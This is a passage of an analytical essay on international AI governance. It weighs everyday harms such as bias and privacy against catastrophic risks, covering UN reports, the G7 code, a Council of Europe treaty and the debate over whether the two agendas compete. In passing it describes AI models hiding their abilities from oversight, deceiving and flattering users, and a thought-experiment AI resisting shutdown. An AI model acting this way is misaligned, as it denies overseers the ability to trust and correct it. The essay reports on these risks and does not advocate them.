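The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first publication, covers both kinds of harm. The panel treats privacy and non-discrimination as human rights, and warns that AI-powered surveillance lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations. It also warns that catastrophic outcomes are possible if AI capabilities keep improving faster than methods of managing their risks. In its view, the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI agents gain more freedom to act, and current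 oversight can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. The panel lists bias and loss of control together among four "prominent" risks that AI will diverge from human goals and values. The other two are deception by AI and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and confirm what they already believe.

The panel covers bias only briefly, though. It describes in a few sentences how biased AI can lead to discrimination and whom this affects most, whereas the 2025 safety report had a full section with evidence and countermeasures. The panel says much more about AI performing unequally across languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". Such errors are serious, but a government can't learn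 from research on languages whether AI hiring tools reject women more often.

The panel's coverage of catastrophic risks also has gaps. It could not reach confident conclusions about how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military matters, so it did not assess autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

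The handover is therefore incomplete. In the press release for the preliminary report, the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027, which could cover bias and privacy more fully. Meanwhile, the panel plans shorter briefs on pressing subjects, including child safety, the effectiveness of governance and the environment, one of the subjects the safety report had dropped. The examples do not include bias, privacy, biological weapons or loss of control, though the panel may add others.

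The press release also gives a different impression from the report, and a journalist who read only the release could easily conclude that the panel was mainly concerned with catastrophe. In it, Bengio spoke of "catastrophic harm" and Ressa of risks "to our species". None of the four people quoted mentioned bias or privacy, although Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned that AI could displace workers and widen inequality.

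The panel's findings go to the Global Dialogue, where 193 member states meet companies, academics and other organisations. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University. Governments can discuss both kinds of harm there, but the Dialogue does not make binding rules. Ressa told UN News (2026) that AI needed a multilateral solution and that the UN could provide one, but she asked whether its member states would act.

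### The UN resolutions and the Hiroshima code

The General Assembly had passed two resolutions on AI before it created the panel. The first, proposed by the United States and adopted in March 2024, warns that badly designed or misused AI could reinforce bias, lead to discrimination and interfere with privacy. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. Its coverage of catastrophic risk is limited to general references to accidents and threats from malicious actors. The second, proposed by China and adopted in July 2024, is mainly about helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

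Development was also prominent when the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue. The United Nations' account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, gives their purpose as promoting sustainable development and bridging digital divides. This emphasis resembles the New Delhi summit's, but the panel's broad mandate allowed it to cover both agendas.

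None of these resolutions obliges a member state to change its laws, because the Assembly can set up UN bodies and make recommendations but cannot legislate for governments.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, took another approach and put both agendas' risks in one list. In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, its leaders published the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The first of its 11 actions is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The listed risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. They also include harmful bias, discrimination and violations of privacy.

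A company that follows the G7's Hiroshima code should test the same model both for help with building weapons and for discrimination. The commitments companies made in Seoul did not require the discrimination test. The code shows that a text about frontier AI can cover both everyday harms and catastrophe. But the G7 did not say how a company should divide staff and testing time between them, and no regulator enforces the code.

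### Everyday harms in a human rights treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty to ensure that the use of AI is fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

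The convention turns concerns about bias and privacy into legal duties, which the UN and G7 texts do not. Each country that joins must adopt or maintain measures to ensure that AI systems respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination, and that people's privacy and personal data are protected. It must also make remedies available to people whose human rights an AI system has violated.

The convention requires governments to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, taking account of how severe and likely those risks are. It does not name engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks or loss of control. A pandemic would threaten the right to life, so a government could apply the convention to a model that might help someone start one. But the government would have to decide for itself which models to test and what result should stop a release. Countries can exempt activities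 that protect their national security, and national defence is outside the convention's scope.

The duties are also weaker for companies than for public authorities. A government can apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks in other ways. Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU made a declaration about private actors when it ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

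The convention was not yet in force in summer 2026. By mid-June it had 21 signatories, including all members of the G7, according to the Council of Europe. Signing shows an intention to join, but a country takes on the duties only by ratifying. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May, 20 months after signing. The Council of Europe says the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

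### Four ways of framing the two agendas

| Text | Where the two kinds of harm appear | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report, 2025 | Together in one list of 13 risks | No |
| Safety report, 2026 | Catastrophic risks and some everyday harms; no sections on bias or privacy | No |
| UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 | Both, partly in one list and partly in separate sections | No |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Bias and privacy named; no specific catastrophe | No |
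| UN Global Dialogue | Open to discussion of both | No |
| Hiroshima code | Together in one list | No, it is voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | Equality and privacy as legal duties; catastrophe not named | Yes, for countries that ratify, once it is in force |

The 2025 safety report and the Hiroshima code list the risks from both agendas together. This makes either agenda harder to overlook, and people who disagree about which matters more can accept the same text. But they disagree again once someone has to allocate money or time. A company with ten testers and a list of eight risks still has to decide which risks the testers work on first, and it may do so without anyone outside seeing the decision.

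The 2026 safety report relies on a division of labour, so specialists can go deeper and nobody has to rank the harms. This works only if the other body has the time, money and mandate to do its part. Between the new edition of the safety report and the UN panel's first publication, neither series had a current assessment of bias. Even after July 2026, the fuller account of bias was still from January 2025.

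None of the texts in the table ranks risks by severity, although the Bletchley declaration came close. Such a ranking would make priorities explicit, but its order would depend heavily on what severity means. Catastrophic risk comes first if severity means the worst possible outcome, but everyday harms may come first if it means the damage people have already suffered. The 2026 safety report avoids this problem by selecting risks for their novelty and uncertainty, though a reader who sees only the table of contents could mistake the selection for a ranking.

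The Council of Europe's convention treats every harm as a human rights issue. This suits everyday harms, because someone rejected for a job by an algorithm can bring a complaint and seek a remedy. It suits catastrophic risk less well. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the danger may be serious, but nobody's rights have been violated yet, and a remedy may be of little use to victims after the harm occurs.

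### Do everyday harms have firmer law and catastrophic risks newer institutions?

The contrast is partly right. The UN panel observes that discrimination is illegal in most jurisdictions, and it cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities. But it found that frontier AI developers set their own risk thresholds for restricting a model, without standard tests or outside verification. The safety report and the network of AI safety institutes began with the summits and are newer than most courts and data protection authorities.

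But the law on everyday harms is firm mainly because of older rules on equality and personal data. The convention written specifically for AI had no legal force in summer 2026. These older rules don't guarantee protection. American law already prohibited racial discrimination when Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in the health-care algorithm. The UN panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but little evidence about whether they work.

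Binding treaties cover some catastrophic risks. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, ban member countries from developing such weapons, with or without AI. These treaties govern weapons rather than AI models, so they set no standard for when a company's model is too dangerous to release. No comparable treaty covers loss of control. The EU AI Act sets binding duties on both agendas, but it applies only in the EU's market.

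The newest international bodies, the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, deal with both agendas. But the panel has less power than some existing regulators. It can warn that a model may escape human control, but it cannot stop a company from releasing it. A European data protection authority can order a company to stop processing people's data and fine it if it refuses.

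## The arguments that the two agendas compete

The treaties, declarations and UN reports leave open whether work on frontier AI has cost work on bias and privacy anything. Those who believe it has make the distraction claim. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the claim without ruling on it. On their account, critics think that a focus on unlikely but enormous dangers diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that already fall mainly on marginalised communities. As a chain of premises, it looks like this:

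1. Attention is limited.
2. Catastrophic risk draws more and more of it.
3. That attention would otherwise have gone to everyday harms.
4. People whom AI harms now are worse off as a result.

The first three premises are empirical. The fourth is largely empirical too, because it holds only if regulators, funders or companies do less about a harm when they hear less about it. Concluding that the attention was misdirected requires a value judgement, because it means weighing the harm to people now against whatever reduction in catastrophic risk the attention achieved.

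Warnings of catastrophe could push everyday harms aside by taking up limited space, such as a hearing or a front page, or by making those harms seem trivial in comparison. According to *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on the blog of the medical publisher BMJ, privacy hazards and misinformation look inconsequential next to human annihilation. Even a reader with unlimited time and attention could come to think of a biased algorithm as trivial through this comparison. The claim is a prediction about what people think, so an experiment can test it.

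### Limited space and limited worry

The idea that public problems compete for attention is much older than the dispute about AI. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest in a problem surges and then fades, often while the problem remains. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed that attention is zero-sum, so one issue can gain it only if another loses it. A typical American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the New York Times usually ran seven or eight on its front page. Cable television was adding airtime, but viewers still had the same number of hours in a day. People named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when surveys let them name as many as they liked.

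Zhu modelled how news moves the public from one issue to another. With one competing issue, his equation amounts to:

change in P = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

P is the share of the public most concerned about the main issue, and Q is the share most concerned about its competitor. M and N are the numbers of news stories about each. All four values come from the previous period, and b and c measure how strongly coverage shifts people's concern. The first term counts people whose concern shifts to the main issue, and the second counts people whose concern shifts away from it.

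In a hypothetical example, 10% of people are most concerned about biased algorithms and 20% about AI catastrophe. The news carries 5 stories on bias and 20 on catastrophe, and b and c are both 0.01. The share most concerned about bias gains one percentage point and loses two, so it falls to 9% even though nobody has stopped covering bias.

Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, using 16 polls and 48 weeks of news from 1990 and 1991. He found mutual competition among the issues but also one-way attraction. Poll respondents were asked for the most important problem facing the country. That question itself creates some of the competition, because a person who switches to a new answer usually drops the old one, even if they care about it just as much.

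Later work covering a longer period supports him. CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a note from the research centre that Zhu directs, summarises a study of about 60 years of the American public agenda. In that study, issues could compete, help one another or coexist, and competition prevailed.

Psychologists have a similar hypothesis about individuals, called the "finite pool of worry". Elke Weber developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, suggesting that people worry less about it as other worries become more prominent. Research after the 2008 recession supported the hypothesis, finding that economic trouble had displaced concern about climate change.

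The pandemic was a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the UK was still under fairly strict lockdown. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for the respondent's own family, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

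Yet Evensen and colleagues found that the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020, though the number of such tweets may have fallen less. People stayed worried about climate change while talking about it relatively less, so a crowded news agenda does not prove that they have stopped caring.

The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts, but describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed. In the survey behind *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, people's emotional response to the pandemic was associated with how they perceived every aspect of climate risk that the researchers measured. One worry may have made people more sensitive to the other, or some people may worry more about everything.

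Climate change was also a familiar subject by 2020. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Concern about biased algorithms may be less well established and so easier to displace.

The best reply to the first premise accepts that attention is limited but questions whether the limit applies to AI coverage or to news coverage as a whole. If an editor reserves two stories a week for AI, a story about rogue agents may well replace one about hiring software. But if interest in rogue agents leads the editor to run six AI stories a week, the extra space may come from sport or tax policy, and coverage of hiring software could grow too. The two AI agendas would then be competing with other topics rather than with each other. Research on recessions and wars cannot show which of these happens in newsrooms that cover AI.

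### Deferred justice

Roytburg and Miller call it "deferred justice" when equality has to wait until speculative future risks are neutralised. Critics developed this complaint publicly in 2023, in response to a series of open letters.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans. They cited, among other research, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models.

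Its authors objected within days in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They attributed the focus on imagined digital minds to longtermism, the view that the well-being of future generations deserves great weight because there could be so many of them. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignored actual harms, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

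The two sides partly agreed. The signatories of the pause letter also wanted independent audits, liability for harm that AI causes and watermarks to identify synthetic media, and the critics endorsed the watermarks. The critics therefore went too far in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, though it did not mention bias, discrimination or privacy. That October, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published a joint letter on both present harms and emerging threats.

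A one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger was further off, harms that AI was already causing should come first, because people could reduce those without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Lazar and his co-authors believed most signatories held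 the second view, and wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. Two Oxford academics, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), had urged a similar focus on present problems earlier that month.

*Nature* went further in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, who have both led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) that it was absurd to assume people cannot worry about two things at once. The findings of Evensen and colleagues lend this some support for individuals, but the reply is weaker for institutions, because a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two subjects.

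A better reply is that work on a distant danger can be as urgent as work on a present one, because it may have to begin well before the harm occurs. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped to organise the extinction statement, noted in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that even 20 years would be little time to build global governance for AI. They compared the problem with climate change, where governments have to deal with present disasters and prevent later ones.

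The organisers did not ask anyone to defer justice either. The Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harms people around the world already felt. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said it would be reckless to ignore present harms and equally reckless to prioritise them exclusively, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Deferral could still be an effect, since funders and officials could postpone work on discrimination without anyone having recommended it.

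### Do companies gain from distant dangers?

Other critics say the warnings serve the interests of those who issue them. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint in an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a closed-door event, preoccupied with the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules" (quoted in Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). They wanted to discuss harms such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants and biometric surveillance.

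The worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. A company could gain from talk of catastrophe in two ways:

- **Avoiding rules on present products.** If lawmakers spend their time on hypothetical superintelligence, a company's hiring software or chatbot may escape scrutiny. An opinion piece in the South African technology publication ITWeb made this argument in 2026, observing that a company can shape regulation by influencing which risks get attention without writing every rule.
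- **Keeping rivals out.** Expensive tests and licences are easier for a rich company to afford than for a start-up. The Conversation published a version of this argument in 2023, pointing out that competitors could replicate ChatGPT from published research. Lazar and colleagues likewise thought that the rules industry leaders proposed would cement their power.

Critics who think companies want to escape rules on current products call for more regulation of those products, while those who think companies want to shut out competitors may call for less regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. He was not asking for stronger protection against bias. The two accounts could both be true of one law, if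 it burdened small developers and did not cover hiring software. That possibility needs to be checked against real laws, as does the belief that lawmakers favour bills about catastrophe.

The Nation quoted Sacks in an essay prompted by the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which he announced on X on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight the next day, according to the British magazine Prospect.

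The episode makes it harder to treat every warning as marketing. Coxon was leaving one of the companies he accused, and a firm doesn't obviously profit when its own staff call it irresponsible. But according to the essay in Prospect, the industry spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seems to believe it. If so, a sincere employee can still spread a story that benefits the industry. In the same essay, the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", objected to how journalists covering AI decide who counts as an expert.

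In the 2023 exchange, Brauner and Chan pointed out that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for industry. This counts against the idea that companies invented the fear, but a company can still use a fear that academics sincerely hold. The critics at DAIR also doubted that academics were independent, describing them as largely beholden to Silicon Valley for money.

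A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit, as when a locksmith tells customers about burglars. Price and Connelly wrote that good safety procedures filter out attacks on the character and motives of people who raise the alarm, unless character or motive affects the credibility of the advice. That exception matters for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as a company's private estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. It matters less for claims about cyberattacks, which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested for itself.

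The charge of regulatory capture has little bearing on whether the danger is real and more on whether a proposed remedy is fair. Someone can accept Hubinger's estimate and still oppose a licence that only three companies could afford. The comparison with tobacco and oil companies that ITWeb used to support its case fits poorly, because those industries played down the dangers of their products, whereas AI companies are accused of exaggerating theirs.

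### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Silva and Oduro (2026) make the third version of the distraction claim in *Whose Safety?*, and it does not depend on anyone seeking profit. They argue that whoever defines AI safety decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Harms classed as catastrophe lead to urgent tests and limits on what a company may release, while those classed as bias are left to a separate field with less influence. On this account, the attention a harm gets depends on its label, and the people who choose the label are mostly frontier developers, government institutes and research nonprofits.

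Silva and Oduro base their argument on the work of Sylvia Wynter, a theorist in Black studies. Wynter held that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity, and places Black people and others outside the norm. Applying this to calculations of casualties, Silva and Oduro argue that a calculation limited to threats to the whole species leaves out racism, however many lives it has damaged, because racism does not threaten everyone. They point out that anti-Blackness helped to justify slavery and colonialism, and conclude that it would count as catastrophic in a calculation based on Wynter's ideas.

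Silva and Oduro also draw on Timnit Gebru, another of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, and Émile Torres. They report that Gebru and Torres trace the intellectual roots of much of the AI safety movement to the eugenics movement, through a group of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism aims to do as much good as possible with the resources available. On this reading, the AI safety movement leaves racism out of "safety" because of the ideas it grew from.

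A movement's history can't show whether its warnings are correct. Whether a model helps someone make a pathogen depends on the model and the person, and a pandemic would also kill Black people, perhaps at a higher rate if their health care is worse. Silva and Oduro could accept all of this and every warning about pathogens, because their main complaint is that the definition leaves out other harms.

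A stronger objection is that a narrow definition of safety need not take anything away from work on bias and privacy. An office could call its work on discrimination "fairness" and its work on pathogens "safety", and give both teams the same budget. The definition does damage only if money or legal force goes to whatever is labelled "safety". Silva and Oduro say this has happened, and they tested part of their argument on published research. Definitions also vary, and ministers at the Seoul summit counted privacy and data protection among the principles of AI safety and security.

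### What would the attention have gone to?

Critics who see catastrophe as a distraction often disagree about what it distracts from. The letter to Sunak included discrimination and surveillance. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors also wrote about exploited workers and artists whose work companies had taken. In the 2026 debate, Prospect listed low-quality AI content, data centres' energy use, lost jobs and the power of the AI industry.

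The Nation argued that talk of machines escaping human control helps people avoid thinking about machines that work exactly as instructed. It was concerned chiefly with war, and cited reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli military used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza.

Each of these complaints may be justified, but together they weaken the third premise. If every newspaper had ignored Coxon, editors could have used the space for Gaza, data centres, copyright or a subject unrelated to AI, none of which would have helped people facing a biased hiring algorithm. Showing that coverage of catastrophe displaced coverage of everyday harms requires showing where the space would have gone, and the essays of September 2026 do not address this.

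The essays are also a small piece of evidence that total attention to AI can grow. Those in The Nation and Prospect both opened with Coxon's resignation and then turned to harms that AI was already doing. In 2023, Popular Science reported the extinction statement alongside complaints about algorithmic harm and stolen data. In each case, news about catastrophe gave critics an occasion to discuss other harms. It is hard to judge how much this helped. Some editors might have run pieces on present harms anyway, and a sentence about algorithmic harm in an article about extinction does not replace an investigation of it.

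The Nation also conceded that nobody could completely dismiss the researchers' fears as fearmongering, and called for governments to nationalise AI companies and create an international non-proliferation system. A government could adopt those measures to prevent a catastrophe, whatever it thought of the distraction claim.

### The argument from the scale of extinction

The reverse claim is that work on lesser harms may be taking time that humanity needs to prevent its own extinction. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, came close to making this claim in a 2023 Democracy Now! interview that Silva and Oduro quote. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton made a milder statement to Rolling Stone, also quoted by Silva and Oduro. He ranked the possibility that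 digital intelligence replaces humans as a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but did not say that anyone should stop working on bias.

Price and Connelly argue that even unlikely catastrophes should be taken seriously, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They roughly estimate that commercial aviation has one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggest that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction corresponds to an expected loss of 800 lives. Hubinger's 10% corresponds to 800 million, excluding anyone not yet born.

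Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sensible passenger would refuse. The example is a good argument against gambling everyone's lives for a modest gain, but it weighs a risk of death against a short delay, while the dispute between the two agendas is about weighing one harm against another. People can also reject the gamble without having to accept AI's other harms, such as bias and loss of privacy.

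The best use of the next year of work depends on how much the work would reduce a danger, as well as on the danger's size. A hypothetical researcher could spend the year either correcting a hospital algorithm or studying how to control advanced AI. If the second project lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average. If it lowered the chance by one in 100 billion, it would save 0.08, and the hospital project would probably be the better choice. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so the comparison depends on a guess. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* made the related argument in 2023 that the unknowns grow so quickly over time that planning around long-range forecasts is impractical.

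Defenders of the argument can reply that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, particularly when the loss would be permanent, and that events have weakened the objection about distance. In 2023 Lazar and colleagues assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was a long way off. Coxon and Hubinger spoke of this decade or the next ten years. If they are right, control research is urgent by anyone's standard. But their estimates are judgements, not measurements. The other half of the 2023 dilemma also now applies to their employers, who have to explain why they continue.

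Even a high estimate of the risk does not justify abandoning work on everyday harms. The first researchers to study a neglected danger may achieve a great deal, but the ten-thousandth may add little, and at some point another person does more good working on discrimination. Many people who work on bias, such as employment lawyers, could not easily switch to controlling advanced AI. Tegmark's remark applies only if extinction happens. People refused jobs or medical care in the meantime will have suffered whether or not it does, and if it doesn't, they will have suffered for nothing.

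The reverse claim also assumes that attention to everyday harms reduces attention to catastrophe. Some supporters of the extinction statement thought catastrophic risk was the harder subject to raise. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the statement's preamble described difficulty in voicing concerns about the most severe risks. That difficulty may have had more to do with embarrassment than with competition from bias. But *Nature*'s editorial asked people to stop talking about doomsday so that they could discuss present risks, which is the plainest request in the 2023 exchange for one agenda to give way to the other. Any claim that people complied needs evidence as much as the distraction claim does.

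## The arguments that they support each other, and where they conflict in substance

Time spent on one agenda might also serve the other, contrary to both versions of the distraction claim. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that privacy and algorithmic bias are connected to the risks of far more capable systems. The two kinds of harm may have the same causes and remedies, everyday harms may build up into a catastrophe, and people with different fears may support the same policy.

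### Shared causes

The hospital algorithm was biased because its designers told it to predict costs when they wanted to find patients who needed care. AI safety researchers fear the same mismatch between the goal people give a system and the one they have in mind, but in far more capable systems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, recounts a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI is asked to make as many paperclips as possible and might kill people to stop them switching it off, or to turn their bodies into paperclips.

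Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields study such badly specified systems and distrust existing tests. On the ethics side, they cite Eriksson and colleagues, who observed in 2025 that many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) don't clearly define what they measure. On the safety side, they cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who in 2024 examined probes, which try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a sentence as true. A probe might instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation. A company that relies on poor tests could overlook both biased and dangerous models.

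Opaque models are a problem for both agendas, but each may need its own solution. Someone refused a loan by an opaque model needs a reason they can act on, such as having too much debt. Safety researchers more often use mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations take place inside a model, so that they can monitor and control it. A description of those computations would not tell the applicant what to change, and safety researchers could not use the reason given to the applicant to find out whether a model hides its abilities.

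The hospital case also did not need such a map, and the algorithm could not stop researchers from retraining it. The AI in the thought experiment resists correction, which is a different and much harder problem.

Lack of accountability is a better example of a common cause, because it leaves developers with little reason to look for either kind of harm. But outside pressure can address one kind and not the other. The Seoul commitments did not cover discrimination, and a discrimination lawsuit gives a company no reason to find out whether its model helps people carry out cyberattacks.

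### Shared remedies

Audits, incident reporting, access for outside researchers and protection for whistleblowers make it harder for a company to hide any kind of problem. The hospital study and the UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated network also went through similar steps, which helps show how much the two agendas share.

| Step | Hospital algorithm | Cyberattack test |
|---|---|---|
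| Get access | Inputs, objective, scores and patients' health records | Models with their safeguards switched off |
| Decide what to measure | Whether Black and White patients with the same score are equally ill | Whether a model can take over a hardened network |
| Run the test | Compare the records of almost 50,000 patients | Let each model attack the network repeatedly |
| Publish | The gap in illness, and who would get help without it | Success rate, time and cost |
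| Act on the result | Predict illness instead of cost | Strengthen the safeguards or limit who can use the model |

A single law could give auditors access to AI systems to test for both bias and catastrophic risk, require them to publish their findings and let a regulator order changes. But auditors would choose and run the two kinds of test quite differently. Those looking for bias need statisticians and data about people, while those testing for cyberattacks need security engineers and isolated computers. They may also publish different amounts of detail, because seeing the full method helps people who think an algorithm has treated them unfairly, but a full account of a successful cyberattack could help the next attacker.

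Someone also has to decide what to test first. Suppose a law gives auditors ten weeks with a new model before its release, and that proper tests for bias and weapons uplift take six weeks each. The law helps both agendas, but if the auditors start with weapons uplift, they have only four weeks left for bias, so the two agendas still compete for the auditors' time.

Incident reporting works better for security breaches than for bias. When AI agents broke into Indian organisations, the AI companies' reports to CERT-In were useful both to people worried about privacy and to people worried about control. A biased score produces no comparable event, because each patient sees only their own treatment, and a hospital cannot report an incident that nobody has noticed. The law can protect whistleblowers who reveal either kind of harm, but employees have no findings of bias to disclose if their company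 never compares its model's results for different groups.

Some technical methods also serve both agendas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular material from a trained model, such as someone's medical records or instructions for making a pathogen. Both fields also study differential privacy, which limits how much a system can reveal about any one person in its data.

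The two fields overlap most directly on human values. Safety researchers developed reward models, which learn from people's judgements which answers a system should prefer. Several papers that try to connect the fields use reward models to ask whose values and which moral reasoning an AI system should follow. Critics reply that no single target can represent values people disagree about. If they are right, better reward models could make an AI system more obedient without making it fairer to people whose values were left out.

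### Can everyday harms build up into a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, while accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that add up to an existential catastrophe. If catastrophe can happen through accumulation, some work on everyday harms is also work on preventing it.

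She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals get into homes through smart appliances, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, while the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust what they see or hear begin to riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

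In a decisive catastrophe, one AI system reaches into every part of society at once, whereas in an accumulative one, many systems each damage one part and the damage spreads because the parts depend on one another. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that watch individual sectors and share what they find. Privacy and equality regulators could plausibly belong to such a network.

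One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but societies kept functioning, so it gives limited support to the idea of a collapse without recovery.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that people will fight back. He says Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that worsens the danger and leaves out opposition that could slow or reverse it. He makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which cites her hypothesis as related work. In its scenario, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems take over what humans used to do.

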